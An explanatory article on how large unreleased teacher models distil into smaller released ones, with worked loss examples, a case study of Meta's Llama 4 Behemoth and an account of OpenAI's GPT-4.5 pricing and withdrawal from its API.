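# Releasing distilled models while the largest models stay internal

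## How a large model trains a smaller one

Some AI developers train a very large language model, use it to teach smaller ones, and release only the smaller ones. In April 2025, for example, Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and credited their quality to a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it held back, saying the model was still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced all three, calls Behemoth a "teacher".

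Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to make a smaller model perform like a larger one. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. An unreleased teacher is one that its developer does not offer to the public.

### Size, compute and the cost of answering

A language model handles text as tokens, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's training mixture for Llama 4 contained more than 30 trillion tokens.

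Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only part of the network, so they have two parameter counts. Total parameters must all be held in memory, while active parameters are those used to process a given token. Maverick sends each token to one of 128 "expert" blocks and to one block that all tokens share. It has 400 billion total parameters but only 17 billion active ones. Behemoth has nearly two trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones, so it needs about five times as much memory as Maverick and roughly 17 times as much arithmetic per token.

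That arithmetic is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it, which grows roughly with active parameters times training tokens. Research compute covers all the compute a developer uses to build models, including experiments, models it never releases, and synthetic data, meaning training text or examples written by a model.

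Training a model is a large one-off expense, while running it to answer users, called serving or inference, costs money for every token it generates. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note that the model size that makes the best use of a training budget grows with the budget, so the best model a developer can train becomes slow and expensive to run. They add that inference typically costs significantly more than pretraining, the initial stage of training on general text. Distillation is one way to reduce the cost of serving. The developer spends heavily on a large model that few people will query, then transfers its abilities to a smaller one that is cheap to serve.

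### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), written at Google, gave the method its name and its usual form. It starts from the observation that the probabilities a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Ordinary training labels leave this information out because they give the right class and treat all the others as equally wrong.

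In a language model the label is the next token in the training text, the hard target. The soft target is the teacher's full set of probabilities over the vocabulary at the same position. To distil, a developer runs the trained teacher over a body of text and takes its probabilities at each position, runs the student over the same text, and adjusts the student's weights to lower a loss with two terms:

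loss = (1 − λ) × hard + λ × soft

hard = −log s(x)

soft = −Σ t(a) log s(a)

Here x is the token that occurs in the text, s gives the student's probabilities, t gives the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. Kim and Rush (2016) used the same weighted sum for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*.

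A made-up example shows the difference between the terms. The text so far is "She poured the tea into a", the next word in the training text is "cup", and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from hard term | Push from soft term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| mug | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| flask | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
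| shoe | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.29 |

With natural logarithms, the hard term is −log 0.40, or 0.92, and the soft term is 1.29. At λ = 0.5 the loss is 1.10. The soft term's minimum is 0.97, which it would reach if the student matched the teacher exactly. The last two columns show the direction in which each term moves the student's raw score for a token, calculated as the target probability minus the student's probability. The hard term lowers "mug", "flask" and "shoe", since none of them is the word in the text. The soft term raises "mug" and "flask" slightly and lowers only "shoe", so the student also learns which other words would make sense in the sentence.

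Hinton and colleagues also added a temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature flattens the distribution, so that small differences among unlikely answers count for more in training. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. When they removed every 3 from the data used for the transfer, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one bias term.

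The best weight for the soft term is unsettled. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard term, Kim and Rush got better results at λ = 0.5 than at 0.9, and Busbridge and colleagues found that dropping the hard term worked about as well as the best mixture. Meta varied the weights during training. It also computed most of the targets while Behemoth was still in pretraining, so that one set of computations served both models. Meta calls this variant codistillation.

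Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that, for a student of fixed size, improving the teacher helps up to a point and then does harm, because the student can no longer imitate it. They also found that a developer who would have to train a teacher to distil a single student should use the compute to train the student directly instead. Distillation works better when the teacher already exists or will serve several students, provided the compute used to train each student stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. These models are small by current standards and the results cover only pretraining, but they suggest that distillation suits a company that sells a family of models better than one that sells a single model.

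### Learning from the teacher's writing

The student can also train on text that the teacher wrote. Kim and Rush trained a teacher, had it produce an output for every input in the training set, and then trained the student on those outputs. The loss has only the hard term, with the teacher's token in place of the original author's. Their student translated 10 times faster than the teacher with little drop in quality.

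The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples from R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller models started as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, since a model can easily be trained on text from a model of another family.

The method's weakness is that the student sees only contexts the teacher produced, and a strong teacher rarely makes a weak student's mistakes. Once the student makes one, it is in a situation its training never covered, and its errors compound. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice will seldom reach.

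### Grading the student's own answers

The remedy is to have the student write the text and the teacher score it. Agarwal and colleagues describe a general version in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In the form that Thinking Machines uses, the student answers a question, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The penalty on each token is the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's. In the example above, a student that wrote "shoe" would receive a penalty of log(0.30/0.01), about 3.4, while one that wrote "mug" would receive a small reward.

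Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning and none to the wrong final answer, which followed from what came before. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, gives one reward for the whole attempt without showing the student where it went wrong. According to figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, cited by Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition test from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while grading by a teacher raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The Qwen team was reporting on its own models, but Thinking Machines repeated the exercise with a similar set-up and went from 60% to 70% with a small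 fraction of the compute it estimated for further training on teacher-written text.

A teacher can also grade whole answers, which gives coarser feedback than grading every token. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, describes developers using one model to judge another's answers against a written rubric in fields such as writing or strategy, where no answer key exists.

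### Weights or outputs

These methods require different kinds of access to the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes teachers that supply answers, judge answers or supply probabilities. Answers and judgments are text, so anyone who can query the teacher can collect them. Matching soft targets requires the teacher's full probability distribution at every position, and marking each token requires at least the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. Both also require the two models to divide text into the same tokens, so developers usually use them within one model family, as *RAPID* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) observes. The teacher's weights are not strictly necessary, but anyone who has them can compute the probabilities, which the owners of closed models seldom give out. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*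 (2026) notes that the strongest teachers for training models to operate websites usually offer neither full probabilities nor a shared tokenizer.

An outsider who wants to learn from a closed model can therefore use only its text. Unnamed sources alleged that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 without permission. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* explains that a third party could not have done this in the full sense, but could have learned a good deal by asking o1 questions and training on the answers. A developer with its own unreleased teacher can use every method described above, even on the same student. Qwen3-8B is a published example of combining methods. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that Alibaba gave it no reinforcement learning of its own, and that its reasoning ability came from a 235-billion-parameter teacher, through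 both the teacher's text and feedback on the student's own outputs.

### Four release states

"Unreleased" covers several situations. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and borrow from the International AI Safety Report a division of external deployment into public release and release to private customers. Adding the teacher's role gives four states:

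- Public: anyone can use the model, through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights.
- Restricted: only organisations that the developer has selected have access.
- Internal use only: the developer's staff and its own automated systems work with the model, and nobody else does.
- Training use only: the model teaches other models, or writes data for them, and does no other work.

A model can pass through all of these states, so a claim about its state needs a date. On 5 April 2025, Maverick was public and Behemoth, as far as Meta had announced, was used only for training.

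The last two states are the hardest to tell apart from outside. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count generating training data as a form of internal deployment, alongside AI research and engineering. They also apply the term to models that are available outside the company. Under this broader usage, which is more practical, internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. They want developers to disclose whether internal models are distilled variants of public ones and what kinds of tasks they are used for. There is no standard procedure for such reports.

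### Three claims

Reports about unreleased teacher models tend not to separate the claims that a larger model exists, that it taught the released model, and that it is more capable. Meta made all three claims about Behemoth, which is one reason that case is so clear. In other cases, each claim needs its own evidence.

A larger model may exist without having taught a smaller one, since a developer may abandon a big training run or use the finished model for something else. A statement such as "we used distillation in post-training" is also weak evidence that a larger model exists. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) surveys the year's technical reports and finds that in the newest use of the technique, the teachers are usually the same size as the student. Developers take one base model, train a copy in each of several fields such as mathematics or code, and distil the copies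 into a single model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. In the coding company Cursor's Composer 2.5, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher has a hint in its prompt.

A teacher is not necessarily more capable than its student either. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students outperformed their teachers. Saying that a model is "more capable" also means little without a test and a date. Meta claimed that Behemoth was among the world's smartest models while it was still in training, based on several science and mathematics benchmarks. This third claim, about superior capability, is the one that bears on the capability gap, which is the difference at a given date between the best model a developer has and the best it offers the public.

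### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence for the first two claims is a direct statement by the developer that names both models, because only the developer has the training records. The developer's statements about capability are less trustworthy because it has a commercial interest in them, and its denials call for the same caution when the truth would be embarrassing.

The next source is a technical report, which also comes from the developer and often gives more detail on method, but may not name the teacher. Gemma 3's report, as Hugging Face quotes it, describes distillation "from a large IT teacher" (IT stands for instruction-tuned), which could refer to many models. For Gemma 4, Hugging Face only infers distillation from a similar recipe, and that inference is weaker evidence than the report it is based on.

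Reporting based on a named source ranks third, because readers can judge what that person was in a position to know. Anonymous sources, like those behind the DeepSeek allegation, are weaker evidence, about as strong as the next kind, analysts' claims. For example, Patel and AJ assert that the version of a standard training algorithm that developers use internally "is now materially different from the public version". They may well be right, and analysts often have good contacts, but they give no source, so readers can't check the claim.

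A model's low price and high speed are weak evidence that a larger model taught it. They give some indication of the served model's size but almost none of how it was trained. Maverick did have a larger teacher, Behemoth, but its low serving cost comes largely from having only 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters active, and it would have been just as cheap to run without Behemoth. Low prices can also reflect better chips or a thinner margin.

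## Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth

Behemoth is the only one of the six cases in which the developer named its unreleased teacher, published the teacher's size and described how it used the teacher to train a smaller model. Meta did this on 5 April 2025, the day it released Scout and Maverick. By most later accounts, Behemoth was a disappointment, which is probably why Meta did not release it.

### The three models

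The parameter counts below come from Meta's announcement. The token counts and GPU-hours come from the model cards (fact sheets that accompany the weights), as reported in an independent compilation of Meta's disclosures from 2026. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour.

| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
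| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Tokens in pretraining | about 40 trillion | about 22 trillion | no figure |
| GPU-hours in pretraining | 5.0 million | 2.38 million | no figure |
| State on 5 April 2025 | public | public | still training |

Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs using FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits and gives up some precision for speed. Each GPU reached 390 TFLOP/s (390 trillion operations a second), so the cluster did about 12.5 quintillion operations a second. Meta did not give the length of the run, so these figures alone are not enough to calculate Behemoth's training compute.

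The training mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens, more than double the size of Llama 3's. A model can skip part of a mixture or process some of it twice, so the mixture's size can differ from the number of tokens any one model processed. Neither student model's token count is close to 30 trillion.

The GPU-hours on Meta's model cards exclude Behemoth, the teacher model. The 7.38 million GPU-hours that Meta reports are the sum of Scout's and Maverick's hours, and 32,000 GPUs would complete them in under ten days.

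### How Behemoth taught Maverick

Meta varied λ, the weight on the soft targets, during training, but did not publish the schedule. In *Llama 4*, Cameron Wolfe, a research scientist at Netflix, says that Meta probably started with the hard targets and shifted towards the soft ones, so that the student trained on easier material first, which he calls a common form of curriculum. He is guessing, but Behemoth's probabilities would also have been poor early in its own training, so Maverick would have gained little by copying them then.

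If Meta had finished Behemoth first and then run it over all of Maverick's training text to produce soft targets, this would have taken more than five times as much computation as Maverick's own training. Training a model on text takes a forward pass, which computes the model's probabilities for each token, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to lower the loss. A teacher only does the forward pass, but Behemoth is much larger than Maverick. A common rule of thumb allows two operations per active parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. By that estimate, Maverick's own training takes about 100 billion operations per token, while a forward pass through Behemoth takes about 580 billion.

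Codistillation avoids most of this computation because Behemoth had to run forward passes over its training text anyway during its own pretraining. According to Meta, those passes supplied the targets for most of the student's training data, and the company ran extra passes through Behemoth for newly added data.

A drawback of this method is that a model still in pretraining gives worse targets early on, whereas a finished teacher's targets are equally good for every passage. If Maverick learned from passages that Behemoth processed in the first weeks, its targets for them came from a barely trained model. Meta could have limited the damage by keeping λ low for those passages, which would fit with the changing weights, but it did not discuss the problem.

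Codistillation during pretraining also transfers only what the teacher has learned by then. Meta credits part of Behemoth's reasoning and coding ability to post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. For Behemoth, Meta discarded 95% of the example answers to keep the hardest and best, compared with 50% for smaller models, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning with increasingly difficult prompts. Meta does not mention Behemoth in its account of Maverick's separate post-training, although Behemoth could have been among the unnamed Llama models that Meta used to pick out easy examples.

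Meta reported that codistillation brought "substantial quality improvements", but it gave no scores for a Maverick trained without Behemoth. The closest available comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest earlier model, in which all 405 billion parameters are active. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the pretrained Maverick scored 85.5 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 85.2, so Maverick matched it with about one twenty-fourth of the active parameters. However, Maverick also had newer data and a different architecture, so these scores don't show how much of the efficiency gain came from Behemoth.

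### Whether Behemoth also taught Scout

At the top of its post, Meta credits distillation from Behemoth for both released models, but when it explains the method, it mentions codistilling only Maverick. Wolfe takes the "co" in codistillation to mean that one teacher served two students. Meta describes codistillation as sharing forward passes between the teacher's pretraining and the student's, which works just as well with one student.

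Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) also state in *Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Meta distilled Behemoth's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) into both models, but they do not say how they know this.

The benchmark scores don't show whether only Maverick had a teacher. Maverick scores 69.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Scout scores 57.2, even though Maverick trained on about half as many tokens. One would expect this gap if only Maverick had a teacher, but Maverick also has nearly four times as many total parameters, which could explain the difference by itself.

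Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying when the company reported results in late January 2025 that "Llama 4 mini" had finished pretraining and that the larger model was "looking good". Zuckerberg did not say which model the mini was. If it was Scout or Maverick, it finished pretraining at least nine weeks before its teacher, Behemoth, was done. The safest reading is that Behemoth taught Maverick in the way Meta describes, and probably taught Scout too, by a method Meta did not disclose.

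### Meta's scores and the reception

In April 2025 Meta claimed that Behemoth outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. It also claimed the best results among non-reasoning models, meaning models not trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models already scored higher on this kind of test. Wolfe notes that researchers soon pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Meta had left out of its comparison, beat Behemoth on most of the key benchmarks. Nobody outside Meta could run Behemoth to check its scores.

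Outsiders could check Scout and Maverick, and their poor results damaged the whole announcement. Maverick completed 16% of the tasks on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark on which the best models scored about 80%, and neither model reached the top 40 on BigCodeBench, another coding test. Meta did report a reasonable score on a third coding test, LiveCodeBench, but Jeremy Kahn of Fortune later described Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud" (Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

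The worst trouble was over LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta advertised a score of 1417 there, which put Maverick near the top. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for LMArena and did not release. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policies. By the end of April the released Maverick ranked 35th. Zuckerberg said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that ranked near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

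This doesn't prove that Behemoth's scores were wrong, and Meta's executives denied the separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. But the claims about Behemoth appeared in the same post as the LMArena score and had even less outside scrutiny. They are good evidence that Meta had a larger model and used it as a teacher, but weak evidence of how capable it was.

### A teacher that Meta meant to release

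Meta planned to release Behemoth. In a late April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcribed in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*), Zuckerberg described the model as "coming up" and as Meta's first at the frontier. He admitted that Meta was still working out how to make it useful. He said it was so big that Meta had needed new infrastructure to post-train it, and that nobody would want to run it in a consumer product.

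His answer was that developers who download an open model can distil it to a practical size, which he called "the whole value" of a model like Behemoth. He estimated that distillation could capture 90 or 95% of a model's intelligence in something 10% of the size. He did not cite a test for this, and "95% of the intelligence" has no agreed meaning, so the figure is best taken as an executive's impression. Still, his remarks show that Meta intended to use Behemoth to train its own smaller models first, and then to have other developers distil it into theirs.

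According to a May 2025 Wall Street Journal report, summarized in The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*, Meta first scheduled Behemoth's release for April, to coincide with its LlamaCon developer conference, then moved it to June, and then to autumn or later. People familiar with the project told the Journal that engineers were struggling to improve meaningfully on earlier versions, and that some staff doubted the model would live up to Meta's public claims. Executives blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta declined to comment. The company had never publicly committed to a date (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*), so these were delays to an internal schedule that outsiders know only from the Journal's sources.

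In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 14 July the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model, whose weights Meta would not publish. According to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance, and the teams working on the model stopped running new tests after Meta announced the lab.

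The Times relied on two people with knowledge of the discussions. Meta had not yet made a decision, and Zuckerberg would have had to approve one, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Headlines such as AIM's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* therefore went too far. A Meta spokesperson said that the company's position on open-source AI was "unchanged" and that it had never released everything it developed. According to AiNews, Meta did not say whether it would release Behemoth.

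These accounts are anonymous and mostly available second-hand, and some of the sources may have had an interest in the internal argument. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, suspected that people who wanted Meta to stay open were leaking to put pressure on the company. That motive would explain a leak about closed models better than it explains the claims of poor performance, which the Journal's sources had made two months earlier. The strongest support for the reports is that Meta then released no new language model until April 2026, and that model was not Behemoth.

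### Why the model may have disappointed

Patel and his SemiAnalysis colleagues published a technical post-mortem three days before the Times report. It is specific, but they present it as their belief and name no sources, so it is weaker evidence than the newspaper accounts.

SemiAnalysis's main explanation concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the standard design, each token can draw on every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. To save memory on long texts, Meta used chunked attention, which divides the text into fixed blocks and, in most layers, lets a token draw only on its own block. The first token of a block therefore has little access to what came before it. Reasoning models write long chains of steps, and they can lose track of earlier steps when a chain crosses a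 block boundary. SemiAnalysis adds that Meta lacked the tests for long texts that would have caught the problem.

SemiAnalysis also points to two changes that Meta made partway through the run. The first was to the router, the component that matches tokens with expert blocks in a mixture of experts. Meta began with expert choice routing, in which the router picks the best-suited tokens for each expert. This spreads the work evenly across experts in training but works badly when the model writes one token at a time, because there are few tokens to choose from. Meta then switched to token choice routing, in which the router picks the best-suited experts for each token. SemiAnalysis considers the switch itself normal, but says the resulting model was meaningfully worse than one trained with token choice throughout. The second change was to the training data. Meta moved from public collections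 of web text to the output of its own web crawler, which it struggled to clean and deduplicate.

SemiAnalysis attributes these problems to weak research management. In its view, nobody was there to choose between competing directions, and design decisions went into the big run without proper trials at smaller scale. These mistakes are plausible for a team that changed its architecture, data and scale all at once.

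### What a student can inherit

SemiAnalysis argues that Meta recovered part of its investment by distilling Behemoth into Maverick and Scout, smaller models that could avoid some of its design flaws. It also argues that Maverick and Scout were not the best models of their size because they were still limited by Behemoth.

Only some limits would pass from teacher to student. Soft targets carry the teacher's predictions and nothing about its internal design, so Maverick did not have to copy Behemoth's attention or routing. But a design flaw that spoils the teacher's predictions does affect the student. Suppose a story gives its heroine's name on the last line of one block and repeats it on the first line of the next. A teacher whose attention cannot cross the boundary will spread its probability over many names. The soft term then pushes the student to do the same, even if the student's attention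 reaches the right name, while the hard term pushes it towards the name in the text. The damage depends on λ and on how often such cases occur. If both models trained on the same badly cleaned text, however, that text would have harmed the student with or without a teacher.

The mechanism is sound, but there is no direct evidence that it explains Llama 4's weak results. Other possible explanations include a rushed release and faults in the software that early users ran the models on, which Meta's executives blamed for the uneven results. To tell these explanations apart, Meta would have to compare Maverick with a version trained without Behemoth or with a better teacher.

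Behemoth is a reason for caution in assuming that a developer with a larger unreleased teacher also has a much better model. Meta had Behemoth and used it as a teacher, and the best available explanation for why Meta didn't release it is that it wasn't good enough. Behemoth may still have been better than its student, Maverick, while falling short of rival models and Meta's own claims. But the capability gap between Meta's best model and its best public model was probably much smaller than the 17-fold difference in active parameters suggests.

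### Muse Spark

Meta released its next language model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as "small and fast by design" and as the first of a series in which each generation tests the approach before Meta builds a larger one. For Llama 4, Meta had instead trained its largest model alongside the small ones and used it to improve them.

In a longer technical account with the same title, Meta claims that its new training recipe matches the capabilities of Maverick, which it calls "our previous model", with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta bases the claim on a series of small test models and does not say whether Maverick's compute total includes any of the compute used when Behemoth helped train it. Neither announcement mentions Behemoth.

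Neither mentions distillation or a teacher for Muse Spark. Both state that larger models are in development, and in principle one of those models could have taught Muse Spark while still in training, as Behemoth taught Maverick. Meta's account of the order in which it builds its models makes this less likely. Meta's silence is only weak evidence against a teacher, because in 2025 it was advertising Behemoth and had every reason to mention it, whereas after Llama 4 it had less reason to draw attention to an unreleased model. There is no public evidence that Muse Spark had a larger teacher, and Meta has not publicly ruled one out.

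Meta's attitude to publishing weights has clearly changed. Muse Spark was closed at launch, available only through Meta's own products and to selected partners, though Meta hoped to open-source later versions. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Wang meant to keep some of the largest new models proprietary while offering open versions of others. Axios did not report how Meta would make the open versions. Distilling them from the proprietary models would be an obvious way, and Meta would then be deliberately withholding the teacher models.

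## GPT-4.5 and the cost of serving a very large model

Zuckerberg said that nobody would want to run Behemoth in a consumer product, but Meta never tested this by releasing the model. OpenAI ran a similar test with GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. On 27 February 2025 it released the model to ChatGPT subscribers and to developers through its API, the paid interface that lets other companies' software query a model. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API.

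### What OpenAI sold

*Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) presented the model, which was not a reasoning model, as the next step in scaling up pretraining. OpenAI has not published its parameter count or training compute. In the first version of the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", an unclear phrase that does not give a size. The same passage called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model", a line that OpenAI dropped from the updated card, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the training run needed more compute than any one cluster had, so OpenAI spread it over several while "aiming for another 10x jump". These remarks suggest a model several times larger than GPT-4, but OpenAI has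 confirmed only that GPT-4.5 was its largest.

GPT-4.5's prices were very high. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) compares them with those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* adds those of o1, OpenAI's most expensive reasoning model in the comparison. The last row shows GPT-4.1, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the API.

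| Price per million tokens | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |
| o1 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 |

GPT-4.5 cost customers 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. OpenAI said the model was "very large and compute-intensive", which made it more expensive than GPT-4o and not a replacement for it. But the price doesn't directly measure the cost of serving the model, because a high price also keeps demand down, and OpenAI was short of GPUs. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of GPT-4.5, a ‘Different Kind of Intelligence’*, chief executive Sam Altman said the launch began with subscribers to the most expensive plan because the company was out of GPUs.

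In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, o3-mini scored 87.3%, GPT-4.5 36.7% and GPT-4o 9.3%. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. That is an improvement, but a small one for a price 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's. Willison reports that GPT-4.5 scored 45% on Aider's coding test, about twice GPT-4o's score but below those of o3-mini and the open model DeepSeek V3.

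In the replies to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 is live in the API!*, one developer called the model underpriced and expected to spend more than $100,000 a month on it. Another answered that it cost ten times as much as any other model, and that better instructions could get nearly the same results from cheaper ones. Nobody can check either claim, but the disagreement illustrates that a very large model is commercially viable only if enough customers gain more from its extra quality than they pay for it.

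### Withdrawal from the API

OpenAI warned when it launched GPT-4.5 that it might not keep the model in the API. On 14 April 2025, it announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July, because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency". OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives the same two dates and names GPT-4.1 as the replacement. GPT-4.5 remained available to paying ChatGPT customers at that time.

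OpenAI's own scores support a weaker version of its claim about performance.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0% | 54.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 48.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 69.5% | 66.3% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 54.0% | 49.1% |
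| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding jobs, share of pay earned) | 37.3% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 scored clearly higher on two of these tests and slightly lower on the other four. The price difference was much larger than any difference in scores. For a typical mix of input, output and repeated text, OpenAI put the average cost per million tokens at $68 for GPT-4.5 and $1.84 for GPT-4.1, a 37-fold difference, although the two mixes may not be the same and GPT-4.1 had a larger discount for repeated text. Low prices have lasted. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol, its cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, the same $2 input price as GPT-4.1.

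OpenAI probably withdrew GPT-4.5 mainly to free up GPUs. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a report that Ammon News reposted, that the company was withdrawing the model "to prioritize building future models". Serving a model takes GPUs that could be used for training, so OpenAI could have wanted to withdraw GPT-4.5 even if it made a profit on every query.

GPT-4.5 is an imperfect test of whether very large models can sell, because it lacked the reasoning training that made smaller models better at mathematics and code, and it launched during a GPU shortage. It shows only that in 2025, size alone did not add enough quality to justify the cost of serving GPT-4.5 to developers.

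### Whether GPT-4.5 taught later models

GPT-4.5 would make a natural teacher for distillation because it was expensive to serve and OpenAI replaced it with a cheaper model that was about as good. No source shows that OpenAI distilled it into GPT-4.1 or any other model.

The best evidence on whether GPT-4.1 was distilled from GPT-4.5 comes from Latent Space's podcast interview *GPT 4.1* (2025), from the day after GPT-4.1's launch. When the host asked, Michelle Pokrass, who led a post-training team at OpenAI, replied that distillation was "really meaningful, especially for the small models", and that her team had "pulled out some of the things" that made GPT-4.5 good, such as its instruction following, and put them into GPT-4.1. She was in a position to know, but neither confirmed nor denied it. Her reply is equally consistent with training GPT-4.1 on GPT-4.5's answers and with reusing the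 instructions, human ratings and methods her team had prepared for GPT-4.5.

Pokrass also said that the standard GPT-4.1 was a new "mid-train", meaning further training between pretraining and post-training, while the mini and nano versions had new pretraining. The standard version therefore seems to have started from a model that OpenAI had already pretrained, which makes codistillation like Maverick's unlikely. It could still have been distilled from GPT-4.5 later. The mini and nano versions could have been trained with a teacher model from the start of pretraining.

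OpenAI confirmed that it had developed techniques for training larger models "with data derived from smaller models" and used them to improve GPT-4.5's grasp of nuance and its conversation. It also promised to bring the qualities that users liked in GPT-4.5, such as its humour and writing, to future API models, but did not say how. The model's reference page, *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, lists distillation as "not supported", but this refers to a feature for customers and doesn't show whether OpenAI distilled the model internally.

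### Why size raises the cost of an answer

The cost of serving a model depends mostly on the arithmetic for each token, the memory that holds the weights, and the number of users who share the machines. Llama 4 is a convenient example because Meta published the models' sizes.

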